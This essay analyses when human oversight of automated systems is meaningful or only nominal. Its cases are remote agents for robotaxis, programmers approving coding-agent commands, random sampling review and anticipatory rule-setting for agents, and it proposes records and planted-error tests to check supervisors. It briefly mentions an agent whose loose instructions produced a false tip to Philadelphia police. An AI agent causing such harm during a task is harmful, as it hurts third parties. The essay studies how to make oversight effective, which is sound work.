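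Suppose a car sends a clear, current image of a school bus to a remote agent who has no other requests waiting and plenty of time to study it. Occasional oversight is most likely to be meaningful in a case like this, because the car requests help at the moment its software is uncertain.

The agent has causal power if the car acts on the reply. They can see the bus, but Sterz and colleagues would also require them to know what their answer will do. An agent who thinks "No" only labels the bus, and doesn't realize that it releases the car, lacks part of that knowledge. The agent also needs a way to reply that they can't tell, which should keep the car waiting, so that they don't have to guess when unsure.

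The arrangement would still fail the tracking condition if the car drove on whenever the agent thought the signals were probably off, because even a small chance that children are crossing is a reason to wait.

A company can make this oversight meaningful by explaining what each answer does, adding a "can't tell" button and having the car wait unless the agent is nearly certain. An agent who still answered without looking would deserve real blame.

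### The same question in a backlog

Now suppose requests have piled up, as they did in the San Francisco power cut, and each car waits two minutes for an answer. If the picture was taken when the car sent its request, the agent is judging a two-minute-old scene. The bus may have left, or children may have started crossing. The agent's knowledge is now poor, although the job description is the same. The car could restore some of that knowledge by sending a fresh picture when the agent opens the request.

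The agent also has less causal power, since a correct answer cannot undo the two minutes a car has already spent blocking a junction. The agent can still take the time to look properly, but this makes the other cars wait longer. Measuring handling time would add to the pressure to hurry.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven discuss a pilot whose collision avoidance system leaves him unable to do what he should. The pilot is responsible if a check before the flight could have revealed the problem and he failed to make it. If he was not at fault, responsibility may trace back to the designers or others who prepared the aircraft. They add that designers have a duty to make such checks possible. A remote agent can hardly inspect tomorrow's workload before accepting a shift, so responsibility for a backlog traces back to whoever set the staffing. The company could also show agents the length of the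 queue, let them report when they can no longer keep up, and require managers to take cars off the road when they do.

### A stream of approvals

A programmer who approves commands from coding agents has full causal power over them, because clicking "deny" stops the command. The command is also shown on the screen, so on paper the programmer has both the authority and the information that the law would require.

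Occasional oversight is weakest where it depends on the supervisor's self-control. After dozens of harmless requests, Anthropic's paid testers approved nearly every dangerous command they saw. Article 14 would have developers help people stay aware of this tendency, but awareness alone does little to stop it. Approval late in a long session is therefore close to nominal, even though the same person may review a plan carefully an hour later.

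Asking for approval less often would help if the remaining requests are the right ones. In *When Agents Act Unwatched*, Shi and DiFranzo (2026) recommend putting checkpoints before actions that are consequential and hard to reverse, that are highly uncertain, or that affect people other than the user. They write that a checkpoint after a payment or a sent message "records consent too late". An agent that only reads a file may not need to ask at all.

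### One case and the whole fleet

Someone who reviews a random 2 per cent of actions after they have taken effect cannot prevent the harms they find, though they can sometimes have the damage repaired. There is a 98 per cent chance that nobody will review the action that harmed a particular victim, so this oversight is nominal as protection against any given harm.

The same review can be a good way to find a recurring fault. Suppose all 100 of the invented company's harmful actions have one cause, so that the fault appears in one action in every 100, and the reviewer recognises it 60 per cent of the time. Each reviewed action then has a 0.6 per cent chance of revealing the fault. The chance that 200 reviews reveal it at least once is:

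1 − (1 − 0.006)²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.70

After two months the chance is 91 per cent. Once the company knows about the fault and fixes it, it prevents 100 harms a month, whereas the same number of reviews, carried out before the actions took effect, prevented 1.2.

All of that benefit depends on someone fixing the problems the reviewer finds. If nobody reads the reviewer's report, the review prevents nothing. The reviewer usually has no power to change the software, so somebody who does must have a duty to respond, preferably by a deadline.

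Random review is also poor at finding rare faults. If each of the 100 harms had a different cause, the reviewer would have only about a 1 per cent chance of noticing any given one in a month. A clean sample also does not prove that a system is safe. If this reviewer found no fault in 200 actions, the result would still be consistent with nearly 250 harmful actions among the 10,000, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level.

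Occasional review could protect individual cases if the company used the reviewer's verdicts to train a program to predict the reviewer's verdict on every other action. If the program checked all 10,000 actions in advance and stopped half of the harmful ones that the reviewer would have caught, it would prevent 30 harms a month. But a random sample contains only about two harmful actions a month, which is very little to learn from, so the company would have to add planted examples. The company would also be responsible for the program's wrong predictions.

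### Can requiring oversight do harm?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green (2022) argues that bad oversight can be worse than useless. He reviewed 41 policies that call for people to oversee government algorithms and found that most of the evidence suggests people can't do it. They follow an algorithm's wrong advice and override its good advice. Explanations of an algorithm's output can make matters worse by leading people to trust it more when it is wrong.

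According to Green, requiring oversight then gives officials a false sense of security, and they adopt systems they would otherwise have rejected. If an algorithm is so unreliable that people must keep overriding it, he thinks the agency should improve it or stop using it. The requirement also moves accountability from the leaders who chose the system to the staff who operate it.

Green's clearest example is from Detroit, where police arrested a Black man because of a wrong facial recognition match. The technology companies and the police chief blamed the people who had used the match. The chief said that "it wasn't facial recognition that failed", although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time. Green accepts that the investigators could have been more thorough, but he holds the chief and the companies more responsible because they had chosen to put such a system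 into use.

Much of Green's evidence concerns predictions, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime, which a reviewer cannot check by looking. It is much easier to see a bus's stop arm in a clear picture, so his doubts about human ability apply more to a programmer approving unfamiliar code than to a remote agent with a good view of the bus. His argument about accountability applies to both. He also says that even perfect oversight can legitimise a system that should not be in use. For example, even if remote agents made no mistakes, it would still be an open question whether empty robotaxis should drive past schools at pick-up time.

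Sterz and colleagues reply that it is too early to dismiss oversight when there is no agreement on what would make it effective. They cite cases in which people did catch a system's errors. Green himself mentions one such case, in which child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of an algorithm's mistakes.

Better design can make occasional oversight more likely to be meaningful. Sterz and colleagues describe a method in which a classifier produces a set of possible answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability. The machine proceeds if the set has only one answer, and a person chooses if it has several. On some tasks, this made the joint decisions more accurate. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), based on workshops about oversight work, adds that designers can't stop a malicious supervisor but can make the job motivating enough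 that people want to do it well.

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes possible tests ranging from simple checklists to expensive experiments. A checklist can confirm that there is a stop button, but finding out whether people press it in time takes an experiment.

Green would welcome such experiments. He wants agencies to test how people work with an algorithm before adopting it, to keep monitoring afterwards, and to get public approval. So the disagreement is mostly about what to assume before the results are known. Green would presume that oversight doesn't work unless the agency proves otherwise. That presumption is also right for a fleet, because the operating company controls the supervisor's job, holds the data, and profits if regulators overestimate how well oversight works.

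### Supervising before the agent acts

Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) argue in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* that much of a supervisor's work should happen before the system starts. They think that checking every action of a software agent defeats the purpose of having one, while checking overall patterns reveals some harms too late. They propose that the person in charge write a "normative agenda" of rules, values and conditions under which the agent must stop and ask. The agent then works alone within that agenda, and the person later inspects what it did and revises the agenda.

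Their example is an agent that handles dozens of emails an hour for a research leader. She cannot approve each reply without doing the job herself, but she can tell the agent in advance which correspondents matter, what is confidential and when to ask her.

Baum and colleagues see this as a way to satisfy the tracking condition. A self-driving car may respond to every reason to brake or give way and still fail to reflect the passenger's wish to arrive safely rather than quickly. Someone has to build these broader aims in, because no single decision to brake or merge contains them.

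They also hold that whoever sets the agenda must answer for what the agent does, even if they were not at fault, because they had an earlier chance to take precautions. Answering for something here means explaining and justifying it, which is a lighter burden than blame. In a fleet, the company sets the agenda by deciding when its cars request help, so on this account it must answer for harms that no remote agent had a chance to prevent. A programmer who runs agents alone must answer for their own instructions.

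Baum and colleagues distinguish failures of specification, translation, compliance and inspection, which suggest that different people are at fault. The false tip to the Philadelphia police involved at least two of these failures, because the instructions were loose (specification) and the logs were searched late (inspection).

The weakness of this approach is that people often want a human supervisor specifically for situations that nobody foresaw. Inspecting the logs and revising the rules helps only when such a situation recurs. Oversight is also nominal when someone writes three pages of rules but never reads the logs.

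Shi and DiFranzo think the industry has made more progress on logs than on the controls that should go with them. They searched 63 public papers and documents about agents for clear descriptions of each safeguard.

| Safeguard | Documents that clearly describe it, out of 63 |
|---|---|
| Monitoring records of what the agent did | 37 |
| Where a person or policy can stop the agent | 6 |
| Whether whoever checks the result is independent of the agent | 4 |
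| How to recover from a wrong action | 2 |
| How an affected person can challenge an action | 1 |

They chose documents with a lot of technical detail, so the sample is not representative, and companies may have unpublished controls. Still, their main point is sound. Somebody may use a log as evidence to hold a company to account, but the log does little for a person who is harmed by an agent and doesn't know the log exists.

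### Whose blame changes when oversight is nominal?

Sterz and colleagues' formula helps determine how much blame a supervisor deserves. Someone who lacks causal power, knowledge or self-control lacks part of what moral responsibility requires, so the more they lack, the less they should be blamed. Someone who has all three but doesn't care whether the system hurts anyone is also an ineffective supervisor, but deserves more blame. A supervisor's lawyer therefore has to show which condition failed, not just that the oversight was ineffective.

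Responsibility also depends on why the supervisor lacked self-control. A supervisor who arrives drunk lacks it during the shift but is still responsible, because they chose to drink. If the company's 12-hour shifts exhausted the supervisor, the company is responsible.

The company's blame does not rise automatically when the supervisor's falls. If a well-rested supervisor has an unforeseeable seizure, neither may be to blame, although the company should probably still compensate the victim. But if the company gave the supervisor more requests than anyone could read, the supervisor is less to blame and the company is more to blame, because the company caused the overload that excuses the supervisor.

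A company deserves still more blame if it knew the oversight was nominal and cited it to reassure a regulator or the public. Running the system with no supervisor and saying so would have been more honest, and would have let customers and regulators demand other protection.

Supervisors also have some duty to speak up. Someone who marks hundreds of changes as "reviewed" without opening them has misled everyone who relies on that label, even if reading them all was impossible. How much blame they deserve depends on whether they could have reported the problem without losing their job.

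In the drone experiment by Faas and colleagues, people without a meaningful choice also felt they knew less and had less to do with the crash, which fits the philosophical conditions. But a pseudo-choice could mislead them, so investigators need records of what the supervisor could actually have done.

### Records that would show the difference

An operating company could produce most of the evidence from its ordinary logs, if it also planted errors with known answers.

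| Record | Sign of real oversight | Sign of nominal oversight |
|---|---|---|
| Requests, with what the supervisor saw | Most dangerous cases reach a person in a form they can judge | Most harms come from cases nobody saw |
| Response times | Supervisors take longer over hard cases and still answer in time to matter | Supervisors spend a second or two on everything, or answer too late |
| Overrides | Supervisors stop actions that reviewers later judge dangerous, and the system obeys | Supervisors never intervene, or the system proceeds regardless |
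| Planted errors | Supervisors reject far more of these than of ordinary requests | Supervisors reject both at about the same rate |
| Follow-up | Each recurring fault has a named person and a dated fix | Reports receive no reply |

The override rate is the easiest of these figures to collect, but also the easiest to misread. Green notes that some European guidance treats a decision as solely automated if people agree with the algorithm too often. But two supervisors could each reject 3 per cent of ordinary requests, while one rejects 80 of 100 planted errors and the other rejects three. The second supervisor does no better than chance at catching errors, and a rule that demanded more overrides would only encourage that supervisor to reject more requests at random.

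Collecting the records can also distort them. Sterz and colleagues warn that people may hesitate to override a system if they have to file a report each time. The company should log overrides automatically and ask for reasons only in a sample of cases, including some where the supervisor approved the system's decision.

The company should also compare response times within one type of request. Two seconds may be enough to recognise a parked bus in a clear picture, but nobody can read 200 lines of code that quickly.

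The company should also decide in advance what result would make it stop relying on its supervisors. It might decide that if they miss more than one planted school bus in 100, its cars will wait behind every bus until it drives away, whatever the supervisor answers. Without such a limit, the company can always describe a bad result as a reason for more training and keep the cars running in the meantime.
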